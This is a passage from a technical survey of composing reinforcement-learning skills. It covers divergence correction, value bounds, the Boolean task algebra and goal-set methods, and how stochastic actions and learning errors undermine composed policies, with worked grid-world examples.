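Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, looked for tasks on which averaging fails. They compared averaging with generalised policy improvement, which works out how well each old skill would do on the new task and follows the better one at each step. This method never does worse than the best single old skill, but it can miss chances to satisfy both tasks. They combined three pairs of tasks in an 8 × 8 grid. The table gives the results when both tasks had equal weight, so the new reward was the average of the two old ones.

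| Pair of tasks | Averaged Q-functions | Better old skill at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Go left, go up | good | often misses the chance to do both |
| Go left, go right | poor, commits to neither side | good |
| "Tricky" pair | poor | poor |

The "tricky" pair shows why agreement between two skills can be misleading. In one corner of the grid, some squares give a reward of 1 for the first task and 0 for the second, and others give the reverse. The opposite corner gives 0.75 for both. Each skill on its own goes to the corner with the 1s, so the two agree until they are almost there. Averaging the two skills' values leads the agent to that corner too, where it gets an average reward of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

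Similar failures occurred with simulated bodies. A four-legged "ant" controlled by averaged values ended up between two incompatible goals. Van Niekerk and colleagues saw a milder failure in their video game when they averaged "blue" and "square". The agent usually did well at collecting the blue square but behaved oddly near beige squares, which satisfy half of the instruction.

Hunt and colleagues' solution is to learn the error and subtract it. For a reward that gives weight b to the first task and 1 − b to the second, they prove that the exact soft Q-function is:

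Q = bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C

C(s, a) = −αγ × expected log(sum over next actions of π₁^b × π₂^(1−b) × e^(−C/α))

Haarnoja and colleagues' bound assumes that the agent will always run into the worst possible disagreement. The formula for C instead gives the most weight to actions that lead to little disagreement later, since an agent that acts well can choose them. In the "tricky" grid, C is large for moves towards the corner with the 1s, and subtracting it sends the agent to the corner with 0.75 for both. The correction gave optimal behaviour for all three pairs. It also led a simulated arm and the ant to the better target. The proof does not require a deterministic environment.

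The correction requires more training but no new experience in the environment. C is in effect another value function, and the agent must learn one for each pair of skills (45 for ten skills), covering every weight b. Combining three or more skills makes C considerably harder to estimate. Hunt and colleagues also tried learning C only for equal weights and multiplying it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This shortcut relies on assumptions they admit are "not justified", but it worked almost as well as the full correction in most of their tests.

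### Bounds for other combinations of rewards

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, generalised these results to a broad class of functions that combine rewards. At every step, the new reward is a function of the old rewards, such as their maximum or minimum. The generalised results also cover environments with randomness and rewards given before the end of a run.

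| New reward at each step | What the old Q-values guarantee about the new one |
|---|---|
| Larger of the rewards (OR) | at least the largest old Q-value |
| Smaller of the rewards (AND) | at most the smallest old Q-value |
| Weighted sum, with positive weights | at most the same weighted sum of Q-values |

OR is no longer exact in this setting. Suppose a path earns a reward of 1 on task A at its first step and 1 on task B at its second. Without discounting, its total reward is 1 on each task, but taking the larger reward at each step gives a total of 2. Taking the smaller reward at each step gives 0, although the path earns reward on both tasks. A step-by-step AND therefore requires both rewards at the same step, which is often not what an instruction means.

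Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the Q-value from the other side. They measure how far the combined Q-values are from obeying the ordinary equation for Q-values. At the junction, the smaller Q-value for going east is 0.9. But that move earns no reward, and the best combined value at the fork is 0.81, so the equation gives only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, a mismatch of 0.171. They treat such mismatches as the rewards of an auxiliary task, and the combined Q-value can be wrong by at most the highest value achievable in that task.

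In this example, the robot can collect the mismatch of 0.171 on every round trip between the junction and the fork, for a discounted total of 0.9. The true value of going east is therefore between 0 and 0.9, and the same calculation puts the value of going west between 0.08 and 0.81. Both ranges are correct, but they overlap too much to show that west is better. Finding the second bound also requires solving another reinforcement learning problem, as does Hunt and colleagues' correction.

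The bounds that need no extra training can still help an agent learn a composed task. Adamczyk and colleagues trained agents on an OR task in a small maze and penalised Q-values that broke the bound, which quickly eliminated violations. Another version applied the bound only when the agent chose an action. Its learned Q-values remained inaccurate, but it scored well because either old skill was enough to solve the task. A high score on an OR task is therefore weak evidence that the Q-values are accurate.

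### Average reward and conjunction

Even a perfectly corrected average is exact only for the average reward, which is a different goal from AND. If the corner that rewards both tasks in the "tricky" grid gave a reward of 0.4 for each task instead of 0.75, its average would be 0.4. The corner that rewards only one task would average 0.5, so the corrected agent would rightly go there. Under the minimum, the shared corner would still be better, because it would score 0.4 and the other corner 0.

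Maximising the average comes closer to satisfying both tasks when each task is either satisfied or not at the end of a run. An ending that satisfies both has an average of 1, and an ending that satisfies only one has an average of 0.5. Without discounting, an agent that maximises the average satisfies both tasks whenever it can. If it can't, it satisfies one and gets 0.5, although the conjunction has failed. With a discount of 0.9, an ending that satisfies both but is eight moves away is worth only 0.48, so the agent prefers a room next door that satisfies one task.

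An average can rule something out completely only if one of the scores is minus infinity, which high scores elsewhere cannot offset. Urain, Li and colleagues (2021) used such scores for a seven-joint robot arm in *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning*. They multiplied several policies, as Haarnoja and colleagues did, and gave a score of minus infinity to movements that would bring the arm too fast towards a nearby obstacle. They compared this with two older methods in which each controller picks its own action and the robot adds the actions together, so "forward" and "back" can cancel out and leave the arm stuck.

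When the target was inside a cage of obstacles, the product of policies reached it in 89 of 100 attempts, compared with 55 and 43 for the older methods. In a harder cage it succeeded in 46, compared with 5 and 4. It never hit an obstacle in either cage. But this AND applies only to the next movement, so the arm can still move safely into a dead end. When the hand also had to arrive at a particular angle, success fell to 43 of 100 in the first cage and 14 in the harder one. Urain and colleagues suggest adding a planner for the whole route.

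## An exact algebra of tasks: the Boolean task algebra

Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve the problem at the junction by storing a separate value for every possible ending. They also restrict the tasks, and under those restrictions AND and NOT become as exact as OR.

### The tasks and their operators

A goal, in this theory, is any state where a run can end, whether or not the current task rewards it. In a video game where the player collects one object, every object is a goal. The tasks must meet four conditions:

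- All tasks share the same states, actions and goals, and each action does the same thing in all of them.
- The environment is deterministic.
- Tasks differ only in the final reward for each goal. The reward for every other step is the same in all tasks.
- There are only two final rewards, a higher one for wanted goals and a lower one for unwanted goals.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues sum rewards without discounting and assume that the value of a policy that never reaches a goal is unbounded below. Giving a small negative reward at every step satisfies this assumption, because those rewards add up without limit if the agent never reaches a goal.

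Suppose the higher final reward is 2 and the lower one is −0.1. In the universal task every goal earns 2, and in the empty task every goal earns −0.1. The operators work on one goal at a time:

| Composed task | Final reward for a goal | Result if A gives 2 and B gives −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | the larger of the two rewards | 2 |
| A AND B | the smaller of the two rewards | −0.1 |
| NOT A | universal + empty − A | 2 + (−0.1) − 2 = −0.1 |

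The formula for NOT swaps the two rewards, because 1.9 − 2 = −0.1 and 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.

With two reward levels, 2 and −0.1, the tasks obey every law of Boolean algebra. For instance, "A AND NOT A" is always the empty task, because it gives every goal the smaller reward, −0.1. A third level breaks this law. If task A gives some goal a reward of 1, then NOT A gives it 0.9, and "A AND NOT A" also gives it 0.9 instead of −0.1. Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024), describes a weaker structure for such cases, called a De Morgan algebra. In this structure, NOT NOT A is still A, but a task and its negation can overlap.

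### A separate value for every goal

The extended Q-function takes a goal g as an additional input. Q(s, g, a) is the total reward for taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for ending at g. The agent learns it from a modified reward:

r(s, g, a) = a large penalty, if s is a goal other than g

r(s, g, a) = the task's ordinary reward, otherwise

The penalty must be no higher than the lowest ordinary reward, and no higher than this number:

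(lowest reward − highest reward) × D

Here D is the diameter of the environment, the number of steps between its two farthest-apart states. With rewards between −0.1 and 2 and a diameter of 20, the penalty is −42. Even the longest trip to an unwanted goal loses only 2.1 in reward, so an agent heading for g never gains by ending somewhere else. In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest using the lowest number the data type can hold as the penalty.

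Because of the penalty, the agent also learns how to reach goals that its current task does not reward. While it trains on "blue", for example, it still learns the way to a purple square, which is worth only −0.1. A later task, such as "NOT blue", may need that route.

The learning algorithm is a small change to Q-learning. The agent keeps a list of the goals it has reached so far, and after every move it updates one entry for each goal on the list. If a move ends the run at a purple square, the entry for the purple square shifts towards the final reward, and the entries for all other goals shift towards the penalty. The agent therefore learns about every known goal from each move, but with 40 goals its table has 40 times as many entries as an ordinary Q-table.

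The agent finds the goal and action that together have the highest value, then takes that action. Taking the highest value over goals also recovers the ordinary Q-function, so the extended one contains all the same information.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Nangue Tasse and colleagues asked whether such a large penalty could deter exploration when a neural network stores the values. The reviewer also suspected that an agent might avoid crossing a state that ends other tasks but need not end the current one.

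### Finding the blue square

Suppose the player in the video game can collect one of four objects. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and the final reward is 2 for a wanted object and −0.1 for an unwanted one. The blue square is 15 steps away, so its value is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 when it is wanted and −0.1 − 1.5 = −1.6 when it is not. The table gives the value of each object from the player's starting position.

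| Object | Steps away | "Blue" | "Square" | Universal task | Empty task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Blue circle | 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Purple square | 2 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Purple circle | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

An agent that has learned these four columns can compose new tasks without further training. The next table also includes the average of "blue" and "square", the approximation to AND that Haarnoja and colleagues used.

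| Object | "Blue AND square" (smaller) | Average of the two | "Blue OR square" (larger) | "NOT blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Blue circle | −0.4 | 0.65 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Purple square | −0.3 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Purple circle | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Object collected | blue square | purple square | purple square | purple square |

Taking the smaller value correctly selects the blue square, although that square is by far the most distant object. Averaging selects the purple square, which satisfies only half of the instruction, and ranks the blue circle above the blue square.

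For "NOT blue", the value of the purple circle is 1.6 + (−0.5) − (−0.5) = 1.6, and the value of the blue square is 0.5 + (−1.6) − 0.5 = −1.6. The operators can also be nested. "Blue or square, but not both" is "(blue OR square) AND NOT (blue AND square)", which gives the four objects values of −1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and −0.5. The player again collects the purple square, this time because it is the nearest object with exactly one of the two properties.

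### Why the operators are exact

Every number in the first table is the sum of a cost for the journey and a final reward. The journey to the blue square costs 1.5 in every task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this holds in general: the penalty ensures that the best policy for each goal ends at that goal, and the tasks do not differ in anything that happens on the way. If G is the reward collected on the journey, and x and y are the final rewards in two tasks, then:

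max(G + x, G + y) = G + max(x, y)

min(G + x, G + y) = G + min(x, y)

(G + 2) + (G − 0.1) − (G + x) = G + (1.9 − x)

The left side combines values the agent has already learned, and the right side gives the values it would have learned from training on the combined rewards. The two sides are equal, so training and composing can happen in either order. Mathematicians call a correspondence that preserves operations in this way a homomorphism. Because each operator is exact, any formula built from these operators is also exact, however long it is. The max and min rules hold with any number of reward levels, but the full set of Boolean laws requires two.

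Ordinary Q-values have no shared G. At the junction, the two values of 0.9 for going east belonged to different rooms. Nangue Tasse extends the theory to discounted tasks if they give no reward before the end and no negative final reward, which covers this example. With extended values, the robot would have these numbers at the junction:

| Room | "Staffed" | "Public" | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
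| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gallery | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Office | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

It would now go west and reach the office.

### Most return does not mean a true formula

The theorem guarantees the highest total reward, or return, on the composed task, but not that the run ends in a state where the formula is true. Suppose the blue square is 24 steps away instead of 15. Its value for "blue AND square" is then 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, while the purple square is still worth −0.3, so the optimal policy collects the purple square.

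A wrong goal gives a higher total reward than the right one whenever the right one is more than 21 steps farther away, because each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the two final rewards differ by 2.1. An engineer can prevent this by making the gap between the final rewards larger than the step penalty times the greatest possible difference in distance. If one goal can be 300 steps farther away than another, the gap has to exceed 30. The theorem does not require such a gap, and its conditions even allow the two final rewards to be equal, which makes all tasks identical.

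Discounted tasks avoid this problem if unwanted goals earn exactly 0, because a wanted goal is then worth more than an unwanted one at any distance. However, with a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away shrinks to about 0.00003, which a neural network may not be able to distinguish from 0.

An impossible formula also produces a policy. For "blue AND NOT blue", taking the smaller value for each object gives −1.6, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.5, which matches the column for the empty task. The highest value is −0.3, so the player collects the purple square to avoid further step penalties. It would do the same for "blue OR NOT blue", the universal task, because the purple square is the nearest object. The player therefore behaves the same way whether it is told to collect anything or nothing, and gives no warning that a formula is impossible.

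People can unknowingly write a formula that no object satisfies. Someone who wants two objects might write "the blue square AND the purple circle", but in this algebra that person asks for a single object that is both. No such object exists, so the agent takes the nearest object instead. To collect both, the agent would need to remember what it already has.

An engineer could check whether the chosen goal's value equals its value in the empty task. If it does, the goal is unwanted. With the rewards used here, a positive return also proves that the ending was correct, since a wrong ending never earns more than −0.1. A negative return is ambiguous, because the agent may have reached a wrong goal or a right one that was far away.

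Nangue Tasse and colleagues hope that writing tasks as readable Boolean expressions will help to overcome badly specified rewards. These expressions are easier to inspect than a reward function, but the step cost and the two final rewards still determine whether the agent does what the expression specifies. An engineer has to choose those numbers as carefully as before.

### Four rooms and a video game

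The first experiment used a grid divided into four rooms, with a goal at the centre of each. The agent could move in four directions or stay where it was. A run ended only if the agent stayed on a goal, so it could walk across one without ending the run.

To choose the base tasks, Nangue Tasse and colleagues numbered the goals in binary and turned each digit into a task:

| Goal | Binary number | Wanted in "top" (first digit) | Wanted in "left" (second digit) |
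|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 11 | yes | yes |
| Top right | 10 | yes | no |
| Bottom left | 01 | no | yes |
| Bottom right | 00 | no | no |

Two base tasks distinguish all four rooms. A composed task can include or exclude each room, so there are 2⁴ = 16 tasks. In general, K base tasks give up to 2^(2^K) composed tasks, compared with 2^K − 1 with OR alone. The composed policies were optimal on all 16 tasks. These include "neither top nor left", which sends the agent to the bottom-right room, although neither base task rewards going there.

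Learning an extended Q-function took more experience than learning an ordinary one. For both kinds, the total experience grew in proportion to the number of tasks learned, so extended Q-functions required more by a constant factor for the same number of tasks. However, an agent using them needed to learn far fewer tasks.

A second version had 40 goals along the walls. The OR-only method needed 40 base tasks, one for each goal. The paper gives two different counts for the Boolean algebra. Its formula rounds down the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals and adds 1, which gives 6, but the results caption gives 7. The supplement does not explain the difference, because it demonstrates the numbering only for four goals. In that four-goal experiment, the formula gives 3 but only 2 base tasks were used, so the formula can be too high. Nangue Tasse's thesis rounds the logarithm up instead, which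 gives 2 for four goals and 6 for 40. Six base tasks are enough for 40 goals because six binary digits can number 64.

With 40 goals there are 2⁴⁰ different tasks, about a trillion. Six base tasks have 2⁶⁴ possible Boolean combinations, but many of them select the same goals.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also relaxed two of their conditions in the four-room grid. In one variant, they added a small bonus for being near goals, and in another, a run ended only at goals of the current task. They tested all 16 composed tasks over 100,000 runs, and for most tasks the policies were still optimal or very close to it.

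The method was tested with neural networks in the video game that Van Niekerk and colleagues had used, which contains squares and circles in blue, beige and purple. The network received an image of the screen and an image of the goal, and learned two base tasks, "blue" and "square". The agent then solved "blue or square", "blue square" and "blue or square, but not both" without further training. The objects stayed in the same positions across the 1,000 runs of each task, and only the agent's starting position varied.

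The tasks "blue" and "square" do not distinguish a purple circle from a beige one, so no combination of them means "purple". In a further test, Nangue Tasse and colleagues added "purple" as a third base task. Together, the three base tasks distinguish all six objects, which gives 2⁶ = 64 tasks. The researchers also placed the objects at random and ended each run only at a wanted object. They again report strong results, on three composed tasks. The reviewers considered the experiments encouraging but small, and several asked for harder tests with neural networks. The meta-review recommended acceptance but asked for a response to the concerns about restrictive assumptions.

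### Two value functions are enough

In the worked example, the columns for "blue" and "square" can be filled in by copying values from the universal and empty tasks. For "blue", the two blue objects have the same values as in the universal task, and the two purple objects have the same values as in the empty task. The "square" column is put together in the same way.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this always holds under the four conditions. For each goal, any task's extended values equal those of the universal task if the goal is wanted, and those of the empty task if it is not. An agent therefore needs to learn only the extended value functions of these two tasks, however many goals there are.

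AND, OR and NOT are then applied to sets of goals instead of values, and work as they do for sets of rooms. For "blue AND square", the only goal in both the blue set and the square set is the blue square. The agent copies the universal value for that object, 0.5, and the empty values for the rest, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.5. These are the same numbers as before, but the agent gets them without comparing or adding any values. An impossible formula is also easy to spot, because its set of goals is empty.

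The original method also needs the universal and empty functions, because the formula for NOT contains both. With 40 goals and six base tasks, it therefore needs eight functions. In a grid of 100 squares with five actions, each function has 20,000 entries, so the original method stores 160,000 numbers and the new one stores 40,000.

Other pairs of tasks, such as "blue" and "NOT blue", work equally well if every goal is wanted in exactly one of the two. When the values are exact and undiscounted, one function is enough. Any reachable goal's values in the universal and empty tasks then differ by 2.1, the gap between the final rewards, so the agent can calculate one from the other.

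Parts of this result appeared much earlier. The outline of Nangue Tasse's master's thesis, *A Task Algebra For Agents In Reinforcement Learning* (2020), already relates tasks with two reward levels to sets of goals. One of the 2020 reviewers objected that composing tasks in this way amounts to choosing subsets of the final states. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman with first noticing, in the later paper *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, that the values take only two forms. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof contributed the proof, the method based on sets and the experiments.

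These experiments compared the two functions with a full set of base tasks in four deterministic settings. In the last two settings, instructions have several stages, and the agent composes a new skill at each stage.

| Setting | Functions with base tasks | Functions with goal sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms with 4, 8 or 16 goals | 4, 5 or 6 | 2 | Both reach the optimum; goal sets get there with less training |
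| Video game | 4 | 2 | Similar final return |
| Office grid | 13 | 2 | Nearly the same learning curve |
| Simulated robot with continuous movement | 6 | 2 | Similar learning curve |

In the rooms, goal sets did better even when each function received the same amount of training. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that the max and min operations hurt performance before training is complete. The values in two partly trained functions can favour different routes to the same goal, so taking the smaller value for each action separately can mix parts of both estimates. Copying all the values for a goal from one function keeps that estimate intact.

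The result in the video game was more mixed. Measured by training per function, the base tasks reached good performance sooner, and they fell behind only when Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof counted the training of all four functions. The evidence from the larger settings is also limited, with three training runs each for the video game and the office grid and two for the robot, but it does show that the extra base tasks brought no visible gain in final performance, as the proof predicts.

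Composing a task was also faster with goal sets, and in the rooms the advantage grew with the number of goals.

### What remains of composing skills

Given this result, the agent has learned one skill, going to any chosen goal by the best route, and the formula selects the destinations. This makes it harder to say that the agent combines "blue" and "square" as two skills. The most critical 2020 review called the paper's contribution "a boolean algebra for goal state sets in shortest-path problems". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's picture of the learned policies in the 16-goal rooms fits this description, because the policies for the universal and empty tasks look much alike and the main difference is the size of the values.

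Such a skill is still useful because an agent that has learned the routes to 40 goals can carry out any of a trillion instructions, and people can read from the formula which destinations count as correct. *World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2022) describes the extended function as knowledge of how to reach every goal in a world, which the agent acquires while training on a single task.

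The goal-set method requires a list of the goals that have each property, such as being blue, and the base tasks can also supply that list. An agent trained on the "blue" task learns from its rewards which goals are blue, and an engineer can recover the list by checking whether each goal has its universal or its empty value. Writing the list by hand is trivial in a grid with four rooms but much harder when the goals are camera images. In that case, a task learned from reward could act as a detector for the property.

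Choosing between two stored values is not enough for tasks with more than two final rewards. If a blue square is worth 2, a blue circle 1 and everything else −0.1, the value for the blue circle matches neither the universal task's nor the empty task's. The max and min rules still apply, and *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) develops the theory for such tasks. Because each value is the reward collected along the route plus a final reward, the agent could also calculate the values for a new task by adding its final rewards to the route totals it already knows.

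Learning the routes takes most of the effort. Frasco, Jarvis and Nangue Tasse (2026), in *Learning World Value Functions with Successor Representation and Vision Models*, point out that the agent has to interact exhaustively with every state that matters for reward before it can compose anything. Neither the original operators nor the goal sets remove this requirement, although goal sets reduce how often the agent has to meet it.

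The algebra also leaves out much of what people mean by combining skills. All its tasks have the same rewards along the way, so no formula can specify a different route to the same goal. "NOT gallery" stops the delivery robot from ending its run in the gallery but not from driving through it. Haarnoja and colleagues' robot had to stack blocks and avoid an obstacle, and avoiding the obstacle depended on the path the arm took. Averaging the Q-functions was inexact, but it did combine preferences about the route.

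The construction also depends on deterministic actions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that when actions have random outcomes, every set of desired goals may need its own policy.

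## What chance and learning error do to composed skills

The exact rules for composing skills assume that an action always has the same result. To see how they fail without this assumption, suppose the delivery robot can drop a parcel into one of three chutes. Chute a delivers to desk 1 or desk 2 with equal probability. Chute b delivers to desk 1 with probability 0.6, and chute c delivers to desk 2 with probability 0.6. When b or c misses its desk, the parcel lands in the basement.

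| Chute | Reaches desk 1 | Reaches desk 2 | Larger of the two | Reaches desk 1 or desk 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A skill trained for desk 1 uses chute b, and a skill trained for desk 2 uses chute c. If the robot handles "desk 1 or desk 2" by taking the larger of the two skills' values, it picks b or c and succeeds 60% of the time. Chute a always reaches one of the two desks, but neither skill uses it.

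The error comes from averaging the scores before taking the larger one. Every time the robot uses chute a, one of the two desks gets the parcel, so the larger score is always 1 and its average is 1. The stored values average each desk's score separately, which gives 0.5 for both, so the larger stored value is only 0.5. The general bound that Adamczyk and colleagues proved for OR still holds, since the true value of 1 is at least as high as the larger stored value, but it doesn't identify the best chute.

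Storing a separate value for every goal, as the Boolean task algebra does, doesn't help either. With final rewards of 2 and −0.1 and a penalty of −42 for ending at the wrong goal, the value of chute a for desk 1 is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−42) = −20. Chute b gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−42) = −15.6, so it still looks better. In a deterministic environment, the best policy for a reachable goal never incurs this penalty. Here the robot can't avoid the risk, and the penalty applies even when the parcel ends up at desk 2, which the composed task accepts. Training an extended value function directly on "desk 1 or desk 2" would produce the same numbers, whereas an ordinary Q-function trained on that task would correctly favour chute a.

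Adding the two probabilities gives the right answer for a single drop, because a parcel can't reach both desks. It fails when the robot has an earlier decision to make, such as whether to go to the chutes. The desk 1 skill gives the chutes a value of 0.6, assuming the robot will use chute b, and the desk 2 skill gives them 0.6, assuming it will use chute c. The sum is 1.2, more than any probability can be, because it counts both drops when the robot can make only one with the same parcel.

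### A different best action for every set of goals

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some stochastic environments every non-empty set of wanted goals has its own best action. Their environment has n goals, one starting state and one action for each non-empty set of goals. An action leads to one of the goals in its set, each with equal probability, and carries a penalty of 0.5 divided by the square of the number of goals in the set. The reward is 1 for reaching a wanted goal and 0 for an unwanted one. With three goals there are seven actions, and the table shows the expected return of three of them.

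| Possible endings | Cost | Only goal 1 wanted | Goals 1 and 2 wanted | All three wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | **0.875** | 0.875 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0.056 | 0.278 | 0.611 | **0.944** |

The best action is always the one whose possible endings are exactly the wanted goals. An action with more endings might lead to an unwanted goal, and an action with fewer endings carries a larger penalty. With n goals, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of goals, which is 1,023 for ten goals and about a trillion for 40.

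Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no small set of skills is enough for every environment. A method that takes the maximum or a weighted average of the stored Q-values in each state may need exponentially many policies to stay optimal. This limit applies to the original base tasks and to their own goal-set method.

The proof uses a worst case, and a rather artificial one, because its environment needs as many actions as there are sets of goals. A robot with five actions can't have a trillion different best actions in one state, although its policies can still differ across many states. The proof doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary environments, and it doesn't rule out other methods. In this one-step example, a table listing each action's cost and its probability of leading to each ending would be enough to find the best action for any set of goals. In a longer task,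 the agent would have to use such a table to plan again for every new formula.

One family of stochastic problems escapes the difficulty. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) traces the trouble to the maximum over actions in the equation for optimal values. That maximum disappears in the problems Todorov studied, where an agent pays to change the default probabilities of moving to each next state. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for these problems a single table, M, gives the optimal values for any choice of final rewards. M has a row for each state and a column for each ending, and the agent can learn it from sample moves. The optimal value of a state s is:

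v(s) = λ log(sum over endings of M(s, ending) × e^(final reward/λ))

λ sets the size of the penalty for changing the probabilities. Suppose λ is 1, each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and by default the agent goes to goal 1 or goal 2 with equal probability. Both entries of M are then 0.452. If both goals give a reward of 2, the formula gives 1.9, the reward minus the 0.1 for the step. If goal 2 gives −0.1 instead, the value is 1.32, because the agent raises the probability of goal 1 to 89% and is penalised for the change.

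The agent must be able to change the probabilities of the next states freely. In a deterministic environment, it can do this by choosing its actions at random in the right proportions. The robot at the chutes can't, because no mixture of a, b and c reaches desk 1 more than 60% of the time. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also acknowledge exceptions to their argument, and cite a 2022 method by Infante, Jonsson and Gómez for linearly solvable problems.

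### An approximate guarantee, and when to learn a new skill

In their 2022 paper on lifelong learning, Nangue Tasse and colleagues bound how much value an agent can lose by following a composed policy in a stochastic environment. Nangue Tasse's thesis gives the bound in this form, with shorter symbols here:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [(m + k) × R + ε]

- γ is the discount factor.
- R is the gap between the two final rewards.
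- ε is the largest error in the learned values.
- m is 0 if the formula selects exactly the wanted goals, and 1 if it doesn't.
- k is 0 if the task has a single wanted goal, and 1 if it has several.

In a deterministic environment, a second bound limits the error in the composed values to m × R + ε, so the right formula adds no error beyond that already in the learned values.

The bound for stochastic environments is much weaker. Take a task with final rewards of 1 and 0, no other rewards and a discount of 0.9. If several goals are wanted, which is the case where OR causes difficulty, k is 1 and the bound is at least 20, although no policy can lose more than 1. A different discount doesn't solve this, because 2/(1 − γ) is never below 2. The bound is useful when only one goal is wanted, because it is then 20 × ε, so a learning error of 0.01 lowers the return by at most 0.2.

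The same work also covers an agent that receives one task after another without being told the formulas. Its algorithm decides whether to reuse old skills or learn a new one:

1. The agent tries different endings and lists those that earn the higher reward.
2. For each wanted goal, it joins with AND every known task that wants this goal and the NOT of every known task that doesn't. It then joins the results with OR.
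3. It checks whether this formula selects exactly the goals on its list.
4. If it does, the agent composes its stored values. If it doesn't, the agent learns a new extended value function and adds it to its library.

In one of the thesis's experiments, an agent had learned to fetch keys and to fetch objects of each of three colours, including yellow. It then had to fetch a yellow box. The best formula it could build from its skills was "yellow AND NOT key", along with the NOT of the other two colours. A yellow ball also satisfies this formula, so the agent learned a new skill. While learning, it chose actions using the larger of the composed skill's value and the new skill's value, which sped up training. A predecessor of the algorithm, in *Logical Composition in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020), learned such tasks from scratch.

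Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022), in *Generalisation in Lifelong RL via Logical Composition*, put the number of skills the library eventually needs between the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals and the number of goals itself. For 40 goals, that is between 6 and 40 skills. They tested this in a grid where one move in ten went in a wrong direction. When the tasks came in random order, the agent needed nearly as few skills as when it learned an ideal set of base tasks first.

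However, these limits concern how many skills the agent needs to express every task. The agent may still do badly at a task it can express, and Step 3 would not detect this because it compares lists of goals, not success rates. At the chutes, an agent that knows "desk 1" and "desk 2" would find a perfect match for "desk 1 or desk 2", so it would learn nothing new and fail 40% of the time.

### How learning errors pass through the operators

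Even in a deterministic environment, the rules are exact only if the values are, and an agent's values contain errors. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof measured the effect of random slips in grids of rooms with 4, 8 and 16 goals. A slip sent a move in one of the other three directions, with a probability set between 0 and 0.5. They retrained every value function at each slip probability, then compared composition from base tasks with their own goal-set method. For 16 goals, they evaluated 682 tasks with 200 runs each and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

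Both methods stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare. As slips became more common, both fell below it, and the base tasks degraded faster. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that errors in the base values pass from one operation to the next, whereas their method copies the learned values unchanged.

The first part of this explanation is well founded, because each goal's stored values depend on the task only through that goal's own final reward, even when moves can slip. If the values were learned perfectly, the two methods would therefore produce the same composed function. Any real difference between their returns must come from learning error, because OR's failure under chance affects both equally.

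NOT can make learning errors larger, unlike AND and OR. AND and OR return one of their inputs, so if every input is wrong by at most 0.1, the result is too. NOT adds the universal and empty values and subtracts the task's own value, so three errors can add up. In the video game example, the blue square had a value of 0.5 in the universal task, −1.6 in the empty task and 0.5 in "blue", so its value for "NOT blue" was 0.5 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −1.6. If the agent has learned 0.6, −1.5 and 0.4 instead, it calculates 0.6 − 1.5 − 0.4 = −1.3, which is wrong by 0.3.

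Nangue Tasse's thesis proves that the error is at most ε for AND and OR, and at most 3ε for NOT. For tasks with two final rewards, it lowers the limit for NOT to ε. But that proof treats the task's values as a copy of the universal or empty values, so two of the errors cancel. If the agent has learned the base tasks separately, they have their own errors, and the limit for NOT is still 3ε.

Longer formulas don't raise this limit. Moving a NOT inside a bracket and swapping AND with OR gives the same number, so any formula can be rewritten with each NOT directly in front of a base task. The remaining ANDs and ORs only take minima and maxima, which can't increase the largest error. But a long formula gives the agent more chances to select a badly estimated value, and even a small error can change which direction looks best.

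The experiment fits this account. The table shows how much higher the average return was with goal sets than with base tasks in the 16-goal rooms, grouped by how many base tasks in the formula were negated.

| Share with a NOT | Slip 0.1 | Slip 0.3 | Slip 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.200 |
| 20–40% | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.509 |
| 40–60% | 0.012 | 0.106 | 0.846 |
| 60–80% | 0.038 | 0.226 | 1.343 |
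| 80–100% | 0.039 | 0.301 | 2.343 |

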